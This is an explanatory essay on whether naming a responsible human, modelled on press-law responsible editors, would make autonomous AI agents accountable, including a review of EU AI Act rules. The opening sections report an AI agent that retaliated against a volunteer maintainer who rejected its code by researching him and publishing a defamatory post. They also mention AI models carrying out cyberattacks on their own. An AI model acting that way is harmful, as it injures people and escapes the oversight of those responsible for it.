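# Naming a responsible human for the outputs of autonomous AI agents

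## What it means to name a human for an AI agent's output

Press laws in many countries require every periodical to name one person, the responsible editor, who answers in court for whatever it prints. AI systems now write and publish text, send messages, change software and move money, often without a human looking at the result first. One possible remedy, modeled on press law, is a designated human, meaning a natural person named in advance to answer for what an AI agent produces. People disagree about whether naming such a person would bring real accountability or be only a formality.

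A case from February 2026 shows why the question comes up. An AI agent posting as "MJ Rathbun" submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request as a matter of routine because matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. The agent then searched his past contributions and personal information and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. According to Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the post presented invented details as fact.

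An AI agent published a hit piece on Shambaugh overnight, eight hours into a 59-hour run of activity that continued day and night from a Tuesday evening to Friday morning, according to activity data in the follow-up to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, subtitled "Forensics and More Fallout". Shambaugh took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting on its own, though he could not rule out that someone had told it to hit back at people who got in its way. In theory, he wrote, "whoever deployed any given agent is responsible for its actions", but he had no way to find that person. He asked everyone who ran an agent of this type to check whether it was theirs. The operator later came forward.

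### Who could answer

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little step-by-step human direction. Its output is whatever it produces, including text, code, messages to people or other programs, and transactions such as making a payment or freezing an account. The developer builds the system, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to use under its own authority. When a bank runs an agent on a model it has licensed, both are easy to identify. The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, which is free software that people install on their own computers and connect to commercial or open models. It therefore had several developers and a deployer whom nobody could identify.

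Lawyers also distinguish natural persons, who are human beings, from legal persons, which are entities such as companies that can own property, sign contracts and appear as defendants. Only a natural person can go to prison or worry about a decision, but a company usually has more money. Either kind can hold editorial responsibility under the European Union's exemption from labelling certain AI-written texts.

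A company can be held responsible for an AI system's output without any human being named. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that none of the sources cited in the summaries made those links. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court disagreed and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. AI Overviews are not full agents, but the reasoning (Google built the system and offered it to users, so Google is responsible for what it produces) would apply just as easily to an agent.

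The law could even assign responsibility without a company. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point to maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship. Owners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the court arrests the vessel and can sell it to pay the judgment if no owner comes to defend it. They suggest something similar for an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner: a court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software. Designating a human is the opposite approach, because it requires a person to be responsible.

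Elsewhere the law is unsettled. After two OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks autonomously, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (AFP, 2026) called responsibility for an AI acting on its own an untested legal question. The White House has said it would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts cited in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) doubt that existing US law covers rogue agents.

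### Four things people want from accountability

Someone who demands accountability for an agent may want a person to contact, a person to check its output, a person to punish or a source of compensation. Naming one person can provide any one of these without the others.

Shambaugh had no addressee. Leibo and colleagues use "addressability" to mean having a stable point at which others can identify an entity, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. Humans have this through their bodies, names and identity documents, and companies through registration, designated agents and headquarters. Readers did have an addressee for a second error in the same affair. The news site Ars Technica, covering the story, printed quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had made up. The site admitted the error, and the senior reporter responsible apologised. More than 1,300 readers commented,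 and according to The Shamblog, they knew whom to be unhappy with. Some publishers give readers no such person. Tameez (2026), in *Who answers for an AI journalist?*, quotes an article by Alberto Puliafito about "Dr." Aria Bloom, a fictional reporter since relabelled as an AI research agent, who goes on writing "even if nobody in the room has a name on the door".

An addressee helps after the damage is done, whereas a checker reads the output beforehand and stops it if necessary. The matplotlib rule about human understanding is meant to ensure that someone does this checking. An addressee isn't always a checker. A victim can complain to the name and e-mail address at the foot of a website, but the person behind them may never have seen the post. Checking also doesn't transfer legal responsibility to the checker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point with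 a loan-servicing agent that froze borrowers' accounts after a human reviewer had approved each step. Oversight under the EU's AI Act is a control that lets somebody stop, override or ignore the system, but accountability under data protection law stays with the organisation in charge of the data, even when a reviewer has approved every step.

An individual can be punished with a fine, a prison sentence, dismissal or disgrace, but is often a poor source of compensation for the victim. An employee on an ordinary salary can serve a sentence for a ruinous transaction but cannot repay the loss. A company can pay for everything, but the victim may still feel, perhaps rightly, that nobody ever looked into what happened.

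### What a responsible editor does, and two expectations

The responsible-editor system used for the press is meant to combine several of these roles in one person. *Responsible editor*, from Sweden's media regulator Mediemyndigheten, describes the Swedish version. If a broadcast defames someone or incites agitation against a population group, the editor alone is responsible, no matter who wrote the words. In return, the editor must have the right to decide on the content, so that nothing is broadcast against their will, and must be able in practice to review it first. Editors may delegate some of the reviewing to staff, but they remain responsible.

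Supporters of naming one responsible human expect that person to take more care over the agent's outputs. When a developer, a deployer, the author of the agent's instructions and a reviewer have all contributed to an output, each can assume that another checked it. Naming one person before anything goes wrong removes that excuse. Someone who knows that a court will call on them, and who has the power to refuse, has reason to read closely, ask for better logs and slow the agent to a pace they can follow. They may also decide that the agent should not run at all. Shambaugh similarly argues that reputation keeps people honest only when others can tell who they are, so he wants rules that make each agent traceable to its operator.

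Critics expect that naming a human will produce rubber-stamping, meaning approval without an examination that could have led to refusal, and then a scapegoat. The reviewer in the loan-servicing example handled three hundred proposals a day. Over an eight-hour day with no breaks, that leaves 96 seconds to understand and judge each one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* borrows Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, whom the design places in the chain to absorb blame for a failure but who lacks the authority or information to prevent it. On this view, the deployer benefits even if the reviewer catches nothing, because it can blame the reviewer.

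Some evidence suggests that people in such a position also feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 274 participants supervised a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. Six actions could resolve each situation, and an AI system offered participants all six, four, two or only one. People left with a single option felt less morally responsible if the drone crashed. They did not assign more responsibility to the AI or its developer, so the total responsibility they assigned fell. The experiment measured feelings in a simulation, and a real threat of prosecution might change the result. Still, it suggests that naming someone as responsible may do little to make them feel responsible when they have only one option.

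Much of the dispute, then, depends on whether the named person could have rejected the output. The Swedish conditions are a right to decide and a practical possibility of review, and according to the crumple-zone argument, the named person lacks both. Supporters may well be right about how an editor with both would behave, and sceptics are probably right about a clerk with neither.

Proposals also differ on which human to name. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent's operating limits. It favours strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, so that a firm cannot escape liability by pointing to the agent's autonomous reasoning. It would also have investigators rely on records that the infrastructure captures as events happen rather than on the agent's later explanation of itself. *Data Governance for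 Generative and Agentic AI* also places its remedy before the reviewer's stage, at the point where the loan-servicing agent first based its plan on an inferred attribute. Focusing on these earlier stages seems right for errors that repeat, since one configuration change can prevent thousands of them. It is less obviously right for a single defamatory sentence, which nobody may be able to foresee when setting the limits.

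### Why agents strain the comparison

The editor of a weekly paper can read the whole paper, but a reviewer who keeps ordinary hours falls behind an AI agent on volume and speed alone. An agent can work through the night, as MJ Rathbun did, and a deployer can run many copies of it at once. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete successfully.

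The length of the tasks is a harder problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the capabilities of public models in AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do its tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human completion time. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model runs. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. If an agent had a horizon of 16 hours, a designated human who verified the output of a 16-hour task by redoing it would spend two working days on one item.

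Any such number is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the ordinary variation in speed between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, 16 hours could be as little as about 7 hours or as much as about 37. Even 7 hours is most of a working day, so the reviewer would still face the same difficulty.

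An agent that succeeds half the time overall may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. After several good outputs, the next one a reviewer sees may come from a kind of task that the agent never gets right.

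Checking work often takes less effort than doing it. Editors can check a story without reporting it again by asking where a claim came from, calling a source and drawing on what they know of the reporter. Checking can take very little effort for METR's tasks, because most are self-contained software problems that a program can score. Real work is messier, and METR found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored holistically rather than automatically. Passing an automatic test therefore doesn't guarantee that the work is good, and where no such test exists, the reviewer has to rely on judgement alone.

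Editors also manage people who can learn from a reprimand and want to keep their jobs. MJ Rathbun argued in a comment after the affair that an operator has no such hold over an agent and can do little more than add a note to its instructions. Shambaugh found the comment confused, and it leaves out the operator's ability to switch the agent off. But it is partly right, because fear of dismissal makes reporters check their own work before the editor sees it, and a designated human would have to rely on the agent's design for that first check.

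How much a partial check catches is an empirical question, and researchers use several terms to discuss it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it against other evidence. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves a freeze on the account of a borrower who has paid. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer catches. A reviewer can have a very low detection rate and still make the right decision on most outputs. If 95 of 100 outputs are sound, someone who approves all 100 without reading them is right 95 times but has a detection rate of zero.

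### The kinds of evidence

No single body of evidence covers a designated human who handles an AI agent's output and could face court over it. Legal texts show whom a rule makes answerable and what powers it gives that person, but not whether the person uses them. Press history shows what publishers did when the person named as responsible risked prison, including hiring people just to be named, but the governments involved often wanted to suppress the papers. Modern court and regulator files show whom the authorities pursue, but leave out the errors that editors caught before publication.

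Economic and legal theory can predict when the threat of liability should make a reviewer careful, given assumptions about what the reviewer can see and afford. Experiments on people who check machines directly measure how often they catch errors, but mostly with volunteers who have little to lose. Studies of signatures and personal accountability test whether putting one's name to something changes behaviour, usually in settings without AI. Field records of people approving AI work come closest to the real setting because they cover actual workloads and deadlines, but they seldom include a comparison group of people who were not accountable for the result.

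## How press laws make one editor answer for a publication

Sweden created the post of responsible editor in 1810. *En mycket svensk historia* (Nordin, 2023) traces the post to a principle in the country's 1766 press law, which Gustav III had since repealed. Under this principle, when a publication breaks the law, prosecutors can normally charge only one person in the chain between writer and reader. Germany took the idea of a responsible editor from France instead, and the French had a different aim.

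### A private censor

In his 1889 essay *Die strafrechtliche Haftung des verantwortlichen Redakteurs*, Otto Gerland traced the German rule to a French law of 18 July 1828. He explains that several people often published a French newspaper together as a trading company. The law made them choose one or more representatives, called *gérants responsables* (responsible managers), who accepted the role by signing. These managers had to supervise and direct the editing, though they didn't have to edit the paper themselves. The police had to know who they were. They also signed a copy of each issue, which the paper deposited with the supervising authority, so a manager could hardly claim later that an issue had come out without their knowledge.

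Gerland said openly that the state had created a kind of private censorship to replace its own, which it could no longer keep up. He thought this gave the government more security than before, because the courts could punish a private censor who neglected the job. He also approved of the arrangement, which is relevant to his defense of the strict version of the rule.

Newspapers were also growing, and no single person could take in everything they printed. Gerland gives this as a reason for making one person answer for the whole, because the law then has to pick someone whose duty is to watch over the content. Baden adopted the idea in 1831, Prussia in 1843 and Saxony in 1844, and every German press law passed after 1848 included it. In France, the press law of 1850 kept the 1828 law in force wherever the two were compatible (1851.fr, *Loi du 16 juillet 1850 sur la presse*, 2020).

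### No excuses in France, one culprit in Belgium

The French manager was liable in all circumstances, even when ill, absent or unaware of what the paper had printed. A figurehead with no ability to recognise a criminal article was liable too, and Gerland calls him a kind of scapegoat (*bouc émissaire*). The rule was meant to prevent offences, because a manager with no excuse could stay out of court only by keeping them out of the paper.

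Other laws aimed to find and punish whoever had committed the offence. Old German imperial laws required the authorities to question the sellers and even the buyers of an illegal book, under torture if necessary, to trace it back to its author. Later laws in the German states gave up torture and instead punished a printer or publisher for the offence unless they named the author, or the person before them in the chain, and that person was within reach of the domestic courts.

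This is the origin of cascade liability, under which liability falls on the first person who can be reached on a fixed list (author, editor, publisher, printer). Belgium took it furthest after the revolution of 1830, in reaction to the Dutch authorities' practice of prosecuting anyone with any part in a press offence. By Gerland's account, the constitution of 1831 allowed only one person to be liable for each press offence. Everyone else could go free by naming the person before them on the list, however guilty they were. Gerland thought only Belgium's history could justify such a rule.

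The two designs gave editors different tasks. A French manager had good reason to read the paper before it was published. A Belgian editor needed a reliable record of who had written what, and could then safely read less of the paper.

### Germany's presumption of guilt

Germany's Press Law of 7 May 1874 combined these ideas. It required every newspaper and journal that appeared at least monthly to print the name and place of residence of its responsible editor on each issue. The English text in German History in Documents and Images, *Imperial Press Law (May 7, 1874)*, translates this title as "commissioning editor". Two sections of the law set out the editor's liability.

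Section 20 leaves responsibility for criminal content to the ordinary criminal law, but adds a presumption for periodicals. The court punishes the responsible editor as the perpetrator unless special circumstances rule this out. The prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove that the editor wrote or chose the article.

Section 21 punishes the editor, publisher, printer and distributor for negligence when they are neither perpetrators nor accomplices, with a fine of up to 1,000 marks or up to a year's imprisonment. They avoid punishment if they prove that they took due care or that circumstances made care impossible. Under a remnant of the cascade, they also avoid it if they show, before the first judgment, that the author or someone earlier in the list is within reach of a German court.

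The law did not require the named editor to have edited anything. Gerland compares the editor to someone who guarantees a loan. A guarantor usually takes an interest in whether the borrower can pay, but is liable for the debt even if they never looked into it. A paper could name a different editor for each issue.

Gerland gives several examples of what an editor had to do. An editor who printed a trusted correspondent's article unread was negligent, because the editor could have read it. So was an editor who went travelling without appointing a deputy. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court, accepted only exceptional circumstances as a defence under section 20, such as an illness that ruled out all editorial work, a compositor who had changed the text, or an insult that no outsider could have recognised. A slight illness was not enough, and neither was handing part of the job to someone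 the paper had not named. Not knowing the language of the article was no defence either, because in the court's view the liability existed precisely for such cases.

Gerland's reason for this severity was that editors often claimed not to have read an article that got them into trouble, and some deliberately left a risky article unread to avoid responsibility for it. If ignorance is a complete defence, the law rewards editors for not reading. Friedrich Schwarze, the Saxon chief prosecutor and one of the main authors of the press law, had made the same point in the Reichstag when he asked what the editor's responsibility was worth to the public if the editor could say at any moment that he hadn't read the piece.

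Richard Loening, the law professor whose book Gerland was reviewing, objected strongly to this account in his reply of the same year, *Nochmals die strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit des Redakteurs*. He argues that section 20 is only a rule of evidence. It presumes that the editor published the article knowingly, but the editor can rebut this by showing that they did not know about it, even if they were careless not to know. The careless editor then faces the much smaller penalty under section 21. Loening's example is an editor who takes a short holiday without naming a deputy, during which the paper prints a state secret. On the court's reading, this editor would go to a penitentiary for at least two years for treason, although their actual fault was failing to arrange for a deputy.

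Loening had the better argument about the text, because if section 20 already covered every careless editor, nobody would be left to punish under section 21. He also argued that an editor who skips the check because they know something treasonous is among the articles, and do not want to stop it, is an accomplice. On 6 June 1891 the combined criminal panels of the Reichsgericht moved towards his view. They kept the presumption of knowledge but allowed any facts of the case to rebut it. After that, an editor who could not read the language of an article could presumably escape punishment as its perpetrator but still be charged with negligence.

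### Sweden's sole responsibility

*The Freedom of the Press Act* (Refworld, 2025) places liability for an offence in a Swedish periodical on the person registered as responsible editor when the issue appeared. The act deems that person to have known the content and allowed its publication, so editors cannot avoid liability by proving that they didn't know what was in the issue.

This rule, called sole responsibility, makes one named person liable for a press offence and releases everyone else who took part, including the reporter who wrote the article, the section head who ordered it and the sub-editor who added a worse headline. The editor cannot escape liability by naming one of them, whereas a Belgian editor could.

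The act uses a cascade of liability only as a fallback. The owner is liable if the periodical had no qualified editor, if the owner appointed the editor "for appearance's sake", or if the editor was manifestly incapable of exercising the powers of the post. If nobody can establish who the owner was, liability passes to the printer, and if the printer is also untraceable, to whoever distributed the paper. The clause about appearances is aimed at stand-in editors, whom a paper names to take the punishment. It puts the risk of a sham appointment on the owner, the only person who can make one.

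For books, Sweden holds the author responsible first, if the author has chosen to be identified, followed by the editor of a collection, the publisher, the printer and the distributor. It uses this cascade where a work usually has one obvious author, and a responsible editor where many people contribute and new issues keep appearing. AI agents that produce a stream of small outputs are more like newspapers in this respect.

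### Failure to supervise in Italy and Finland

Italy's press edict of 1848 followed the French pattern by providing for a *gerente responsabile*, or responsible manager. The Constitutional Court later described the person who answered under this original system as an outsider to the paper. The penal code of 1930 instead made the actual editor liable, simply for holding the position. The court upheld this rule in 1956 but wanted parliament to revise the wording, according to a later Senate bill, *Modifica dell'articolo 1 della legge 4 marzo 1958, n. 127*. Parliament did so in 1958, basing the editor's liability on fault.

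Article 57 of the penal code, quoted in Catalisano (2018), now makes an editor liable for negligence if someone commits a crime by means of publication and the editor failed to exercise the control over the periodical's content needed to prevent it. The editor's penalty is the penalty for the crime itself, reduced by no more than a third, so if the author would pay 900 euros, the editor would pay at least 600. The author remains liable. Catalisano describes the duty as active, since the editor must know about everything the paper publishes.

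A single article can make two people liable for separate offences. On 10 January 1995 the daily *Il Giornale* printed an article about a man named Cellino and unpaid electricity bills. According to Corte di cassazione's *Diffamazione a mezzo stampa e di omesso controllo* (2002), the trial court convicted one defendant of defamation and another of failing to supervise, and the Milan appeal court upheld both convictions.

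Italian courts have disagreed for years over whether article 57 makes the editor of an online newspaper responsible. They may not extend a criminal rule by analogy to a defendant's disadvantage, so the article covers a website only if the website is "press". In its first ruling directly on the question, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, refused to apply the article to the editor of an online periodical, partly because online content is not reproduced in multiple copies as print is (Melzi d'Eril, 2024). In 2015 the same court adopted a broader idea of the press that includes all professional news in any medium, and some later rulings held online editors liable. But appeal judges in Milan went back to the narrow reading (Vimercati, 2023). Given this disagreement, it would be rash to assume that existing press laws already cover an AI agent.

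The Finnish Ministry of Justice's *Act on the Exercise of Freedom of Expression in Mass Media* (2003) requires a responsible editor for every periodical, broadcast programme and "network publication", meaning a regularly issued set of online material comparable to a periodical. It exempts websites kept by private individuals. Anyone who commits an offence through a publication is liable under ordinary criminal law. The editor can be liable for a separate offence, editorial misconduct, which is punishable only by a fine. An editor commits it by failing "in an essential manner", intentionally or through negligence, to manage and supervise the editorial work, if that failure helped the other offence to occur. The publisher is liable for damages, so a victim's compensation doesn't depend on what the editor can pay.

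### One article under four laws

Suppose a daily paper prints an unsigned article accusing a builder of bribing a planning official. The reporter made up the accusation. The responsible editor, who has full power over the paper, trusted the reporter, never read the piece and can prove it. Everyone involved lives in the country and the courts can find them. The table shows who is criminally liable.

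| Law | Reporter | Responsible editor | Publisher or owner, and printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1831 | Liable, and nobody else is | Free after naming the reporter | Free after naming the person before them |
| Germany, 1874 | Liable for defamation | Liable for negligence (up to 1,000 marks or a year in prison), but free after naming the reporter before the first judgment | Liable for negligence unless they took due care or name someone earlier in the chain |
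| Sweden, current act | Not liable | Liable for defamation, as if the editor had read and approved the article | Not liable |
| Italy, article 57 | Liable for defamation | Liable for failing to supervise, with the penalty for defamation reduced by at most a third | Outside article 57 |

The German entry for the editor applies only if the court accepts the editor's proof of ignorance. Otherwise the editor is liable as the perpetrator. In Finland, the reporter would be liable for defamation and the publisher for damages. The editor might well pay nothing, because one unread article may not amount to an essential failure of supervision.

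If the reporter has disappeared and nobody knows who they were, the Belgian editor has no one to name and takes the full penalty. The German editor loses the easy way to avoid liability. The Swedish editor's liability stays the same because it never depended on the reporter's identity. The Italian editor is still liable for failing to supervise, but nobody answers for the defamation itself.

Suppose an AI agent wrote the article. A court cannot punish an AI agent, so a Belgian or German editor could not escape liability by naming it, though they might try to name whoever wrote its instructions. The Italian and Finnish rules punish the editor for failing to prevent someone else's offence, and a defence lawyer could argue that there was no offence because no human intended to defame the builder. The Swedish rule looks better suited to this case because it treats the editor as knowing the content,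 so the court does not need to find an author guilty.

### Whom the rule protects

Sweden concentrates liability partly to make prosecution easier and partly so that people can write for newspapers, and talk to them, without fear. Its press act, as published on Refworld, gives authors a right to anonymity and bars anyone from inquiring into their identity in a case about liability for a press offence. Newspaper staff who reveal an anonymous author or source risk a fine or up to a year in prison. Public authorities may not try to identify a source or punish people for using their freedom of the press.

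These protections depend on one another. A court can leave the writer unidentified only if someone else is certain to answer for the article. Schultz writes in *14 dagar av ostoppbar terror*, a 2018 article on Swedish media law, that in return for publishers' far-reaching protection, there must always be somebody to turn to when a publication breaks the law. Sources are still liable if they commit espionage or high treason by passing on information, or if they deliberately release certain secret documents.

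Belgium's rule, by contrast, freed printers and editors from the fear of prosecution by making the author liable instead. The German escape clause has the same effect, since an editor who faces up to a year in prison can avoid it by naming the writer. A cascade that holds the author liable first is therefore a risk for anyone who wants to protect sources.

A legislature can protect confidentiality without making one person solely responsible, as Finland has done. Finnish publishers may keep their sources and their authors' identities confidential, although separate rules can require disclosure in a criminal investigation. An author who is identified is still liable.

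This matters for anyone who wants to apply the Swedish rule to AI. An agent doesn't fear prosecution or need anonymity to write freely. Making one designated human solely responsible for it would release the developer, the deployer and whoever wrote its instructions from liability. These are the people best able to prevent the next error, and most of them need no special protection to speak. There may be a case for protecting a junior employee who configures an agent on orders, but it is much harder to see a case for protecting the company. The Italian and Finnish models avoid this problem because they add the named person's liability to everyone else's.

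### What the named person must be able to do

An editor who could not control a paper would be liable for it only by bad luck, so the laws attach conditions to the post. The most important is that the editor has power over the content. The Swedish act makes any restriction of that power void, including a signed promise to the owner never to hold back a profitable story. The Finnish statute similarly requires the editor to decide on the contents.

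An Italian case shows what can go wrong when someone is liable for a publication but lacks power over it. Members of parliament had immunity from prosecution, so a periodical whose editor sat in parliament had to appoint a responsible vice-editor. When Nino Calarco, the editor of the *Gazzetta del Sud*, was elected to parliament, Biagio Belfiore became responsible vice-editor. Prosecutors charged both of them over corrections that the paper had failed to print. The judge in Messina objected that the law made Belfiore liable without giving him the editor's powers, which exposed him to punishment for other people's decisions. The government's lawyers replied that a vice-editor's duty to prevent offences implied the right to do so. Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 198/1982* (1982) left the point undecided, because parliament had meanwhile changed the penalty and the judge had to reconsider the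 case. The judge's worry seems sound, since an implied right is not much use to a deputy who has to overrule his editor.

France's amended press law of 1881, as reproduced by MELA Project (2018), similarly requires a paper to appoint a co-director within a month of its director of publication gaining immunity.

The other eligibility rules mostly serve to ensure that a court can reach the editor and enforce a penalty. A Swedish editor must live in Sweden and may not be a minor or bankrupt. The German law of 1874 required residence in the Reich and full civil rights. France requires an adult with civil rights but accepts a 16-year-old for a paper produced by volunteers, and Finland accepts anyone over 15 who is solvent and legally competent. None of these rules requires training or experience in journalism, so it is up to the owner to find somebody capable. Sweden comes closest to a test of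 ability by making the owner liable if the editor is manifestly incapable, but this applies only after an offence.

The remaining condition, in Mediemyndigheten's words, is that review must be "practically possible". The Swedish act partly provides for this by requiring an editor who expects to be unable to work for at least a month to hand over their powers to a deputy. The deputy then becomes the liable person, and the deputy's name replaces the editor's on the paper.

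This condition is hard to apply to large papers. In 1976 a Milan court trying Guglielmo Zucconi, the editor of the weekly *La Domenica del Corriere*, asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the rule that one editor answers for everything. The Milan judges argued that the editor of a small local paper can check its contents but the editor of a national periodical with many writers and editions cannot, so it is unfair to treat the two alike. They also recognized that if courts excused editors whenever a paper was too big to check, the editors of the biggest papers could never be punished.

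In 1982, the Corte costituzionale rejected the challenge. It said that the law needs one person whom everyone can identify immediately, and that the editor is best placed to follow what the paper does. It admitted that a single editor of a large periodical may struggle to fulfil the duty, but treated this as a practical problem for parliament to solve. The court explained convincingly why one person should be named, but said much less about how that person is supposed to read everything.

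Other countries let a paper divide responsibility among several editors. The German law of 1874 allowed this if the paper stated which part each had edited, and Gerland recommended it to anyone who complained that a big paper was too much for one person. Finland has the same arrangement today. Dividing responsibility helps as long as each part is small enough for one person to follow.

Online publishing has greatly increased the amount of material a responsible editor answers for. Schultz asked three Swedish newspapers how many items they put online each day. *Dagens Nyheter* estimated about 160, *Aftonbladet* 300 and *Expressen* 450. An editor who tried to read them all in an eight-hour day would have three minutes per item at *Dagens Nyheter*, 96 seconds at *Aftonbladet* (the same as the reviewer in the loan-servicing example) and 64 seconds at *Expressen*. Schultz accepts that editors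 of large media can no longer check everything in detail. Responsible editors already routinely face the overload that critics expect for people who supervise AI agents.

Schultz doesn't think that this undermines the editor's liability, because he thinks it has always rested on control over the publication, not on whether the editor pressed the button or had a chance to consider the item. When the Swedish government proposed a special rule for old articles in online databases, it took the narrower view that editors should answer for what they approved or at least could have considered. The two views are partly compatible if "practically possible" means that the editor could have stopped and read any particular item, not that they could have read them all. Editors of large papers can meet that standard by deciding which stories must come to them before publication. The designated human for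 an AI agent could meet it too, but only if somebody has worked out beforehand which outputs are riskier and the agent holds those until somebody has looked at them.

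## Rules and proposals that name a human for AI output

The European Union has come closest to bringing the role of responsible editor into AI law. Article 50(4) of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires deployers to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

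The publisher of an AI-written article can do without a responsible editor by labeling the article. Publishers don't have this choice under press laws. A Swedish daily, for example, must have a responsible editor.

### What counts as review in the EU

The European Commission explains how it reads this exemption in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

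The Commission defines public interest broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic or cultural development that people might debate. A newspaper that posts an AI summary of its own report on a town council decision has to label the summary or have it reviewed. So does a listed company that uses AI to rewrite information for investors. The rule does not cover fantasy novels, private letters or a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see.

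Human review means that people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control means that an editor-in-chief or similar figure has, and uses, the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. It isn't enough to run a spell-check, merely have an editorial policy, have another AI system check the text, or give "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". If an AI system changes the substance after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

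This standard is demanding for anyone who publishes in volume. If a news site posts 300 AI summaries a day and a proper fact-check takes ten minutes, the checking alone takes 50 hours a day, or seven people on eight-hour shifts. Adding a label takes almost no time. Publishers that already check their articles will probably use the exemption, and sites with hardly any staff will add the label or ignore the rule. That seems reasonable, but it means readers get a responsible editor mainly at publishers that already had one.

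The Commission doesn't list the records a publisher must keep to prove that it reviewed a text. Publishers may rely on the professional standards they already follow. They can also sign a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, and regulators will then focus on whether they follow it. Those who don't sign must explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information. A prudent publisher would record who approved each text, when, and in which version, although even a complete record can't show how carefully anyone read the text. Without such a record, the publisher would struggle to show that no AI system had altered the text after approval.

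### A responsible person who may be a company

The Commission uses "editorial responsibility" to mean ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. An individual, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold it. In one of the Commission's examples, an editor-in-chief controls the content of a newspaper, but the company that publishes it holds the responsibility. The public should be able to find the holder's identity and contact details easily, in a printed paper's colophon or a website's legal information, but the name of a function is enough, so a publisher can use the exemption without naming a human.

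The penalties fall on the company too. Journalists who use AI under their employer's instructions and control are not deployers in their own right, so if a reporter carelessly approves a bad text, the employer faces the fine under the Act, not the reporter. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. A media group with a turnover of 2 billion euros could be fined up to 60 million euros, and a small publisher with a turnover of 2 million euros up to 60,000.

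The fine is for omitting the label without qualifying for the exemption. If the article also defames someone, national law determines who is liable, and a named editor is liable only where the country's press law provides for one. The press statutes identify a person to punish for bad content, whereas under Article 50(4) the promise of a responsible person determines whether readers need a label. Both may encourage somebody to read the text before publication, but a labelling fine on the company gives the individual editor much less to worry about than a criminal charge would.

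### Agents that reveal whom they act for

Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

The European Commission says AI agents should disclose that they are artificial and also "the person on whose behalf they are acting", so that others can see who delegated the task and who is accountable for the consequences. Its examples include agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts, manage correspondence or buy things, as well as coding agents. Providers often can't predict whether an agent will interact with a person. When they can't, they should build the disclosure into the agent's architecture for every situation where such contact is reasonably likely.

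This would give people someone to contact, which Scott Shambaugh lacked when the agent MJ Rathbun attacked him. But it may not work well. The Act requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, and a provider could argue in court that the Commission has added the rest. The provider also doesn't know who will run the agent, so someone else has to supply the name, and a person with bad intentions can supply a false one. The Commission suggests digital identity wallets that can verify an agent's identity and authority, but it doesn't require them.

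Article 50(1) doesn't cover exchanges between machines if their output isn't meant to reach a human. For example, an agent that sends requests to a government server all night would have no human to inform that it is an AI.

### Overseers with powers but no public name

Articles 14 and 26 of the Act cover checking for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also explicitly requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match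 separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Unlike under Article 50(4), a company can't fill the role itself. The overseers can refuse an output, as an editor can under press law, but the deployer doesn't have to name them publicly as a newspaper names its editor. If they miss something, the duty remains the deployer's, and they aren't prosecuted as an editor could be.

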